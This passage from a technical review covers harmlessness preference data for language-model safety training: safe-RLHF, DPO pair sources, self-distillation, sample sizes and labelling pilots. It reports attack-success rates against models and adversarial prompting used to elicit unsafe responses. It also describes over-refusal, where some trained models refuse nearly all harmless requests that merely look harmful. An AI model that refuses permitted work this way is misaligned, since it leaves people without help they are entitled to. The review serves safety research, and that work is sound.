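Here $J_R$ is the policy's average reward, and $J_C$ is the amount by which its average cost exceeds a chosen limit. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The limit was 0 in the first round and a stricter −3 in the other two.

An adjustable weight on cost suits a policy that is becoming safer. Once most responses are harmless, cost mostly reflects differences between harmless responses, and a fixed weight would keep pushing the policy to optimise for them. Dai and colleagues tested seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones brought smaller gains than the adjustable weight.

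Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of safety labels, but on only 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of collecting new data. The researchers didn't run three rounds on the original prompts for comparison, and in each round they measured drift from the previous round's policy, which loosens the KL penalty. Still, they needed the partly trained models to find the prompts that exposed later failures, so the first round's data could not have included those prompts.

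### When the two responses have different authors

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that preference pairs gave some of the worst results when the preferred response came from a strong, well-behaved model and the rejected one came from the model in training. The study used six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model had supervised training on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, followed by DPO on preference pairs. The study compared pairs from seven sources, using the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts for each.

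The researchers tested each model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the published results averaged over the six models. The last column shows the share of responses that counted as successful attacks under refusal-phrase matching.

| Source of the pairs | Attack success, GPT-4o as judge | Range over the six models | Attack success, phrase matching |
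|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 1–29% | 54% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 22% | 4–39% | 36% |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% | 74% |
| Best and worst from a pool of six similar models | 28% | 3–45% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% | 77% |
| A larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% | 85% |
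| SafeRLHF's preferred response over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% | 86% |

The model's own pairs gave the lowest attack success for all six models. But a similar comparison with UltraFeedback prompts showed almost no difference between the sources on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. A developer who tested the sources only on general tasks would have no reason to avoid pairing GPT-4o's responses with the starting model's.

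Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned a shortcut. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the policy wrote every rejected one, training can reduce the loss by making the policy write superficially more like GPT-4o, without making it better at refusing. In the Bradley-Terry score with two features, let $z$ be 1 for GPT-4o's responses and 0 for the policy's. A weight of 5 on $z$ predicts the label with 99.3% confidence even if the weight on harm is zero. The factor $P(1-P)$ is then 0.0066, less than 3% of its maximum, so the pair provides almost no further information about harm.

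The training runs were consistent with this explanation. The loss fell slowly with the model's own pairs, but with GPT-4o's responses it dropped almost to zero within the first few steps while the attacks kept working. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, while the best and worst of a model's own responses overlapped much more. Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Very similar responses may give too weak a signal about harm.

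Nobody has identified the superficial feature. In tests with SafeRLHF's preferred responses, matching the average lengths of the two responses lowered attack success only from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

The labelling rule may also explain much of the damage. In the three worst rows, the outside response automatically counted as the preferred one, whether or not the model's own response was harmful. All six models had already trained on safety examples, so some of the rejected responses were probably refusals, and DPO would then have made refusing less likely. In the "best and worst" rows, a reward model chose both responses. Among those rows, mixing authors raised attack success from 14% to 22% or 28%, a much smaller difference than that between 14% and 54%.

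The ranking here also depends on the judge. By phrase matching, the pool of 11 models gave the safest results, and the models trained on their own pairs came second. The latter evidently gave many answers without a stock refusal that GPT-4o still didn't consider fully harmful.

### A starting model that rarely misbehaves

These results favour using the starting model's own responses, but a model that rarely misbehaves can't supply enough harmful ones. The best and worst of its answers to a harmful request will usually both be refusals. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly on such pairs, and it then refused less than half as often as before. Wang and colleagues' two Qwen models had less of this problem, since they still gave harmful responses to 27% and 29% of requests after training on their own pairs.

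If the harmful responses have to come from another model, it is probably best to take the harmless ones from the same source. In the original SafeRLHF pairs, Alpaca models wrote both responses, and average attack success was 26%, although neither response came from the model in training. When the researchers kept the preferred responses but replaced the rejected ones with the starting model's own, attack success rose to 57%. The replacement also meant that the labels no longer reliably marked the less harmful response, so the rise can't be attributed to mixed sources alone. Kumar and colleagues' audit suggests that many of the preferred responses may themselves have been harmful.

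An earlier version of the starting model, from before its safety training, is another possible source. It would misbehave more often and should write in much the same style as the later version, so using it would remove the most obvious differences between authors. None of these experiments tests this.

A developer can also use the same group of models to write both the preferred and the rejected responses. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano* does this with five open models, filters the results, and randomly picks one preferred and one rejected response for each prompt. Since any of the five models can write either kind of response, knowing which model wrote a response helps predict its label only to the extent that some models misbehave more than others.

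*Safer-Instruct* is hard to reconcile with the shortcut explanation. Responses from GPT-4 and internet users are very easy to tell apart, yet DPO on these pairs made an Alpaca model more harmless. One possible reason is that many of GPT-4's responses were the same stock refusal, so a model that learned to imitate them would also have learned to refuse. That could make the model safer without teaching it which requests deserve a refusal.

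### Pairs that penalise over-refusal

To build the NVIDIA recipe's preference pairs for harmful prompts, the developers got unsafe responses by prompting the models adversarially and by asking them directly, and used a content-safety classifier to detect the harmful outputs. They got safe responses by adding instructions to the prompt that led the model to refuse well, for example by directing somebody at risk of self-harm to a helpline. The recipe also has pairs for safe prompts, which rank a proper answer above an over-refusal.

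For the safe prompts, the classifier checks that the preferred answer is harmless. The developers produced the over-refusals by instructing the models to refuse. Unlike harmful responses, over-refusals don't become harder to obtain as a model gets safer, so the starting model could write them itself.

A dataset needs pairs with over-refusals because on harmful prompts a refusal is nearly always the harmless response, so a reward model can't tell whether the label rewards the refusal or the absence of harm. Suppose a response scores $u$ if it refuses and $w$ if it is harmful, and a harmless answer that does neither scores 0. The harmful prompts only require that:

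$$u > w$$

A reward model with $u = 2$ and $w = 0$ meets this condition by rewarding refusals everywhere and ignoring harm. On a safe prompt, the preferred response is a proper answer, with a score of 0, and the rejected one is a refusal, with a score of $u$. Adding these pairs gives:

$$w < u < 0$$

Refusals now have to be penalised, and harmful responses penalised more. Adding more harmful prompts could not have established this, because they provide no comparison between a refusal and a harmless answer to the request.

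The safe prompts also need to resemble the harmful ones. If they were all about recipes and holiday tips, a reward model could learn to reward refusals whenever a prompt mentioned drugs or violence. The HH-RLHF models showed a similar problem when they refused harmless questions about certain groups of people. The NVIDIA developers took their safe prompts from one of the content-safety datasets they used for harmful prompts, which probably makes the topics more similar.

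The pairs were used to train a reward model, not the policy. The reward model is a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. During reinforcement learning it compares the policy's own responses, 16 per prompt, so the policy never trains directly on another model's text. The reward model improved on general tests during its training, but that training also included large sets of ordinary preference data, so those scores don't measure the value of the safety pairs.

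### Training without harmful responses

Some recent methods use no harmful examples. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 66 short statements about personality. The model had to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and disagree with the other 21, which describe traits like malice and sycophancy. At each step, the method disturbs the model's internal activations in the way most likely to make it give the wrong answer, and trains it to give the right answer anyway. A comparable method for teaching refusals used 150,000 harmless examples and 4,500 harmful ones.

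On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, direct harmful requests and five kinds of automated attack had success rates of 12% to 27% before training and 0% to 6% afterwards. On six other collections of harmful requests, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Training the model on reversed answers, so that it agreed with the bad traits, made it more vulnerable than before to most of the attacks. The content of the statements therefore matters, not just the disturbance from training. The gains were much smaller on Llama-2-7B-chat, where the success rate of the strongest attack fell only from 40% to 34%.

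Both starting models already had Meta's safety training, so they had presumably learned to recognise and refuse harmful requests. The 66 statements may have strengthened that behaviour, but they contain no information about which requests to refuse. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the trained Llama 3 model refused 97.3%. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement because the comparable method refused 99.6%, but a model that refuses nearly all such requests is of little use for them. The method still needed some harmful prompts, because the researchers tuned one version for the lowest attack success, which they could measure only by attacking it.

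On-policy self-distillation uses harmful prompts, but nobody has to supply or label harmful responses. The *student*, the model being trained, starts to answer a harmful prompt. The *teacher* is the same model with extra instructions to refuse such requests. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this approach and tried to fix them.

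The longer a student has been answering a harmful request, the less often the teacher can turn the answer back into a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore started by cutting the student's answers off after 128 tokens. They raised the limit to 1,024 once the teacher could turn at least 75% of answers of that length back into refusals, which happened after 50 training steps.

They also found that much of the difference between teacher and student was in wording. Of the tokens where the two differed most, 71% had nothing to do with safety, which resembles the problem with safe-safe pairs. The researchers trained only on tokens where the teacher turned towards refusing or weighing the risks, about 2% of the total. Without this filter, the average share of safe responses on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 91.2% to 86.1%.

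The table gives the results for three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The safety figures are averages across four sets of harmful requests, and the over-refusal figures are averages across two sets of harmless ones.

| Starting model | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
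| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4% | 91.2% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4% | 98.1% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.2% | 96.1% | 1.4% | 14.6% |

Average scores on mathematics, science and coding changed by about one point at most. The researchers chose the best checkpoint from each run, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

These starting models misbehaved often, and the method depends on that. Take a single point in an answer where the student continues towards harm with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. With the form of KL divergence that Liu and colleagues used, the gradient with respect to the student's log-odds of harm is:

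$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = p - q$$

If $p$ is 99% and $q$ is 5%, the gradient is 0.94, almost as large as in supervised training on safe responses. Self-distillation therefore works well on a model that almost always complies. Once $p$ has fallen to 5%, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing more from this teacher. By the end of training on Qwen3, the student's answers were so safe that the teacher did better when continuing from them than when answering on its own.

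Self-distillation removes the need to write or label harmful responses, but a developer whose model refuses every training prompt still has to find prompts on which it fails. *Latent Personality Alignment* avoids this search during training, at least for a model that can already refuse, but it can't teach a new boundary between harmful and harmless requests. A preference dataset can teach one if it includes examples from both sides of the boundary.

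### When nobody has defined the harm

All of these methods assume that somebody can recognise a harmful response. Casper and colleagues consider the case where a developer has only a rough idea of what might go wrong. In their three-step approach, the developer samples widely from the model to see what it does, has people label the samples and trains a classifier on the labels, and then searches for prompts that produce responses that the classifier flags.

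The researchers' main example was false statements by GPT-3-text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. They asked it for interesting facts, grouped the outputs by meaning and sampled from every group so that unusual statements would be included. They had planned to label each statement true or false, but when they read the samples, they found that many were neither. Some were opinions, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", and others were too vague or obscure for most people to judge, so they added a third label, "neither".

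Two workers labelled each of 20,000 statements. Their combined labels classed 60% of the statements as true by common knowledge, 22% as false and 18% as neither. Each pair of workers gave the same label to only 60.5% of the statements. In most disagreements one worker had chosen "neither", but on 11.7% of the statements the two directly contradicted each other.

For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims that had no third label and contained none of GPT-3's outputs. The search for prompts then failed, producing toxic and nonsensical text that the classifier confidently labelled false, although it made no claim that could be true or false. With the classifier trained on GPT-3's own statements, the search found prompts about American politics, and the responses mentioned common subjects of misinformation.

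If labellers comparing responses for harmlessness must choose one even when neither is harmful, their choice enters the dataset as evidence about harm. An option to mark both as harmless would prevent this.

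## Choosing a dataset and a starting model, and testing the result

Developers usually test whether training on a harmlessness dataset makes a model safer by giving the model harmful requests before and after training and comparing how often it responds harmfully. The test needs more requests when the starting rate is lower.

### Sample sizes and the floor effect

Let $p_1$ be the harmful rate before training and $p_2$ the rate afterwards. The number of prompts that each model has to answer is roughly:

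$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, meaning the test detects a real change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ 80% of the time. The table applies the formula to training that halves the harmful rate.

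| Rate before | Rate after | Prompts per model | Harmful responses expected before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 | 27 and 14 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

When harmful responses are rare, the test requires about 46 of them before training and 23 afterwards, whatever the exact rate. A well-behaved model takes thousands of prompts to produce that many.

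If a developer tests on 200 prompts and the starting model has a harmful rate of 2%, training that removed every harmful response would typically reduce the count from four to zero. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so even perfect training would usually fail a test at the 5% level. A null result here is therefore no evidence against the dataset. With 200 prompts per model, a dataset that halved every model's harmful rate would look effective on a model that started at 50% but useless on one that started at 2%.

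The formula treats the two sets of responses as independent. If both models answer the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt, which is more sensitive. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% then takes about 800 prompts in the best case, where training removes some harmful responses and adds no new ones.

Using more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without guardrails three times with ordinary DPO, changing only the random seed. Its harmful rate on AdvBench averaged 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 percentage points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but if the true value is similar, two runs on equally good datasets would differ by 15 points or more almost a third of the time. A developer who trains once on each dataset could easily choose the worse one.

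When the harmful rate is already near zero, a developer can instead measure how often the model assigns a higher probability to the safe response in a held-out pair than to the unsafe one. On the original release of LLaMA-3-8B, this accuracy was 90.4% after ordinary DPO and 92.7% after Staged-Competence. But accuracy on pairs can predict behaviour poorly. On Qwen3-8B without guardrails, Curri-DPO and Staged-Competence had similar accuracies of 89.2% and 88.8%, but their average harmful rates on three sets of requests were 34.1% and 13.3%.

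### Why RLHF left toxicity unchanged

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) found in *More RLHF, More Trust?* that RLHF hardly changed the toxicity of four base models: Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama-7B. They used about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. They first gave each model supervised training on the preferred responses, then applied either PPO or DPO.

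In the main test, each model wrote five continuations for each of about 1,200 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 1, and the researchers took the highest score for each sentence and averaged those scores. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised training and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change varied between models and was probably within the margin of error. Results were similar with nontoxic sentences and with instructions telling the model to be rude.

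Low initial toxicity could explain the result for the nontoxic sentences. The researchers show the starting scores only as bars on charts, and the charts for these sentences run to about 0.2 at most. A floor effect can't explain the result for the difficult sentences combined with the instruction to be rude, because that chart runs to 0.6 and toxicity had plenty of room to fall.

The content of the data is a better explanation. The Perspective API scored 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones above 0.5. At most 14.3% of pairs could therefore have one toxic and one nontoxic response, so at least 85.7% taught the models little about toxicity. Some of the pairs with exactly one toxic response favoured that response. Their share would be about 39% if toxicity in the two responses were independent, and lower if some prompts tended to draw toxic text from both.

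Li and colleagues also attribute the rise after supervised training to toxic text among the preferred responses, which that training teaches the model to imitate. PPO and DPO then had the opposite effect, because the rejected responses were toxic more often than the preferred ones. Comparing only the original and final models hides both changes. To learn what the preference labels contributed, a developer has to test the model after supervised training too.

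The labels also record kinds of harm that a toxicity score misses. In one pair, a user asks whether to rob a convenience store in the morning or at night. The assistant recommends night in the rejected response and claims to know nothing about stealing from shops in the preferred one. The rejected response is more harmful, but neither is rude. A model could learn a lot from such pairs and still write an offensive ending when given the start of an offensive sentence.

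Weak training is a less likely explanation. The learning rate for supervised training of the two largest models was a fiftieth of the rate for the smallest, but the training clearly changed other behaviour. When the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups, the share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% before training to over 80% after it.

That increase also casts doubt on the study's one positive result. The researchers described 983 immoral actions to the models and asked whether each was wrong. On average, the models failed to condemn 56.8% of them before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Since "yes" was always the correct answer, a model that had only become more agreeable would also have improved. Including harmless actions would have distinguished moral judgement from a habit of saying yes, just as safe prompts distinguish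 harmlessness from a habit of refusing.

Nobody has tested these explanations directly. A researcher could train the same four models only on pairs with a nontoxic preferred response and a toxic rejected one, then run the same test. If toxicity fell, the original mix of pairs would be the likely cause.

### Starting models that misbehave

Researchers often avoid the floor effect by starting from a model that misbehaves. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because improvements in safety and usefulness would be easier to see. The model was also small enough to run their whole method on, and it already worked as a basic chat assistant.

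Alpaca-7B remains in use years later. In July 2026, Xie, Ban and colleagues used it in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* to test a method that lets a user choose how much weight a model gives to helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Alpaca-7B on prompts from a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They used the much newer Qwen3-8B for a separate experiment with HH-RLHF, so they could have used a newer model for the safety experiment too.

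Their main measure was the range of helpfulness and harmlessness scores that a method could achieve, according to two reward models. With Alpaca-7B, the new method scored 2.70, compared with 1.54 for the best earlier method. With Qwen3-8B, the new method scored 1.98 on helpfulness and harmlessness together, compared with 1.68. The smaller gain might reflect a better-behaved starting model, but the prompts also differed. The main results don't include harmful rates, so a reader can't tell from them how often either model misbehaved before training.

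The models without guardrails that Kumar and colleagues used had previously learned to refuse harmful requests, and removing that behaviour doesn't necessarily remove the ability to recognise such requests. DPO may have partly restored the earlier behaviour, which could be easier than teaching it from scratch. Running the same training on a version from before any safety training would help show whether this happened.

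*BSO* instead starts from two small public chat models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its new training method improved both, but its advantage over other methods was smaller on the Llama model, which the researchers attribute to that model's better alignment at the start. That is plausible, but the Llama model is also about six times as large and comes from a different family. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 models that had lost their guardrails, the gain from a better method grew with model size, so a larger model doesn't always gain less. Still, two models aren't enough to establish that the starting rate of misbehavior explains the smaller advantage in *BSO*.

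An experiment is more sensitive when the starting model misbehaves often, but its result is harder to apply to other models. If training on a dataset cuts a model's rate of harmful responses from 90% to 20%, the dataset can evidently teach refusals. A developer whose model already refuses 98% of the same requests still doesn't know whether the dataset would help with the other 2%, which might be unusually deceptive or about subjects the dataset barely covers.

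Alpaca models wrote the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, so its pairs are closer to Alpaca-7B's own behaviour than to that of most other models. Results on Alpaca-7B may therefore overstate how well DPO on these pairs would work for a newer model that makes different mistakes.

Researchers could use two starting models. Training one that often misbehaves would show whether the data can teach harmlessness at all, and training a current chat model would show whether the data adds anything to existing safety training. The chat model would need harder prompts, chosen because it or similar models fail on them. If the researchers choose prompts that this particular model has just failed on, they should sample new responses before training. Some of the original failures will have been due to chance, so the harmful rate would fall on a second attempt even without training.

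### Running a pilot

Before paying for labels, a developer can estimate the mixed-pair rate with a small pilot:

1. Pick a few hundred prompts at random from the planned set, and sample eight responses to each, with the same settings as for the full collection.
2. Have a judge mark every response as harmful or harmless.
3. Calculate the harmful rate and the share of mixed pairs for each prompt.
4. Average the shares over all the prompts to get the mixed-pair rate.
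5. Read a sample of the responses, including some pairs that the judge marked as mixed, and correct the estimate.
6. Buy labels or start training only if the corrected rate is high enough.

If $k$ of the $n$ responses to a prompt are harmful, the share of mixed pairs is:

$$\frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, one harmful response out of eight gives 7 mixed pairs out of 28, or 25%. The formula $2p(1-p)$ gives only 22% at the observed rate of one in eight, because it includes pairs of a response with itself.

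If the starting model will write the responses, the pilot should sample from it. If another model will write them, the developer needs two pilots, one for each model. If the dataset is already finished, the developer can judge a sample of its pairs, as Kumar and colleagues did in their audit, and sample new responses only from the starting model.

Here are three invented prompt sets, with labels that cost $0.50 per pair. In set A, every prompt has a 2% chance of getting a harmful response. In set B, 30% of the prompts always get a harmful response and the rest never do. In set C, every prompt has a 20% chance.

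| Prompt set | Average harmful rate | Mixed-pair rate | Cost per mixed pair | Cost of 1,000 mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3.9% | about $12.80 | about $12,800 |
| B | 30% | 0% | no mixed pairs | no mixed pairs |
| C | 20% | 32% | about $1.56 | about $1,560 |

Set B has the highest average harmful rate but no mixed pairs. A developer who looked only at the average would choose it and waste the whole labelling budget if the aim was to compare harmful with harmless responses. The harmful responses in set B could still be useful if the developer got harmless responses to the same prompts another way, such as by adding an instruction to refuse.

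A pilot of 300 prompts would be enough to tell these sets apart. With eight responses per prompt, set A would produce about 48 harmful responses, and its estimated mixed-pair rate would usually fall between 2.8% and 5.0%.

Checking by hand matters because the judge's errors can reverse the ranking. If its errors are independent, the judge from the earlier example (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) would report a mixed-pair rate of about 5.4% for set A and 6.8% for set B. Every mixed pair it reported in set B would be an error, usually because it flagged one harmful response and missed the other. Reading a few dozen of these pairs would reveal the problem.

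The developer could also reduce the cost of set A by buying labels only for pairs that this judge marks as mixed. About 65% of those pairs really would be mixed, so each mixed pair would cost about $0.77 in labels instead of $12.80. For set C, the same filter would reduce the cost to about $0.53. A good judge therefore removes most of the price difference between the sets. The developer would still have to generate and judge about 29 pairs from set A for each mixed pair that passed the filter, compared with about 3.5 from set C.

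### Rare but severe harms

The cheapest mixed pairs may not cover the harms the developer most wants to prevent. Suppose the harmful responses in set C are mild insults, while those in set A help plan a violent attack. A thousand pairs from set C would teach a model a lot about insults but perhaps nothing about attacks. Without the filter, a mixed pair from set A costs about eight times as much as one from set C, so set A is the better purchase if the developer values a pair about attacks more than eight times as much as one about insults.

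Multiplying the harmful rate by severity gives a rough idea of which set is more dangerous. If the developer considers one response that helps with an attack as bad as 100 insults, set A has an expected harm of 2 per response and set C has 0.2. These weights are value judgements that a pilot cannot measure. The developer should also consider how often real users make each kind of request.

A developer can split the budget between sets. With $10,000 and no filter, spending $8,000 on set A and $2,000 on set C would yield about 630 mixed pairs about attacks and 1,280 about insults. To plan the split, the developer has to run the pilot separately for each kind of harm, because an overall mixed-pair rate of 20% could come almost entirely from insults.

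The test prompts also need to be chosen carefully, because their mix affects the overall harmful rate. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of those prompts but 39% of the test prompts. The models did worse on these harms after ordinary DPO, so the overall harmful rate is about 22% when weighted by the test prompts and about 18% when weighted by the training prompts. Both averages are valid, but a developer worried about one severe harm needs the rate for that harm, with enough prompts to measure it.

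### What a paper should report

A reader needs the following information to judge whether a dataset made a model safer and whether it might do the same for another model:

- The harmful rate of the starting model and of the trained model, with the number of responses and a confidence interval for each. If supervised training came before preference training, the paper should also give the rate between the two stages. Results from several training runs would show how much of a difference could be due to the random seed.
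- The prompt set, including where the prompts came from, how many there are for each kind of harm, whether any also appear in the training data and whether the researchers chose them because a particular model failed. The format and sampling settings belong here too.
- The judge, its definition of harm and its error rates on responses that people have labelled. When Kumar and colleagues compared four automatic judges with human labels on 200 responses, agreement ranged from 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 93.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper should also state whether the same judge selected the training pairs.
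- The mixed-pair rate of the training data, overall and for each kind of harm, along with the shares of safe-safe and unsafe-unsafe pairs. Researchers who remove or relabel pairs should give the figures before and after. *BSO*, for example, drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe and swaps the labels when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, so its training data differs from the published dataset.
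- The over-refusal rate before and after training, on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Without this figure, a reader can't tell whether the model learned which requests to refuse or just refuses more.
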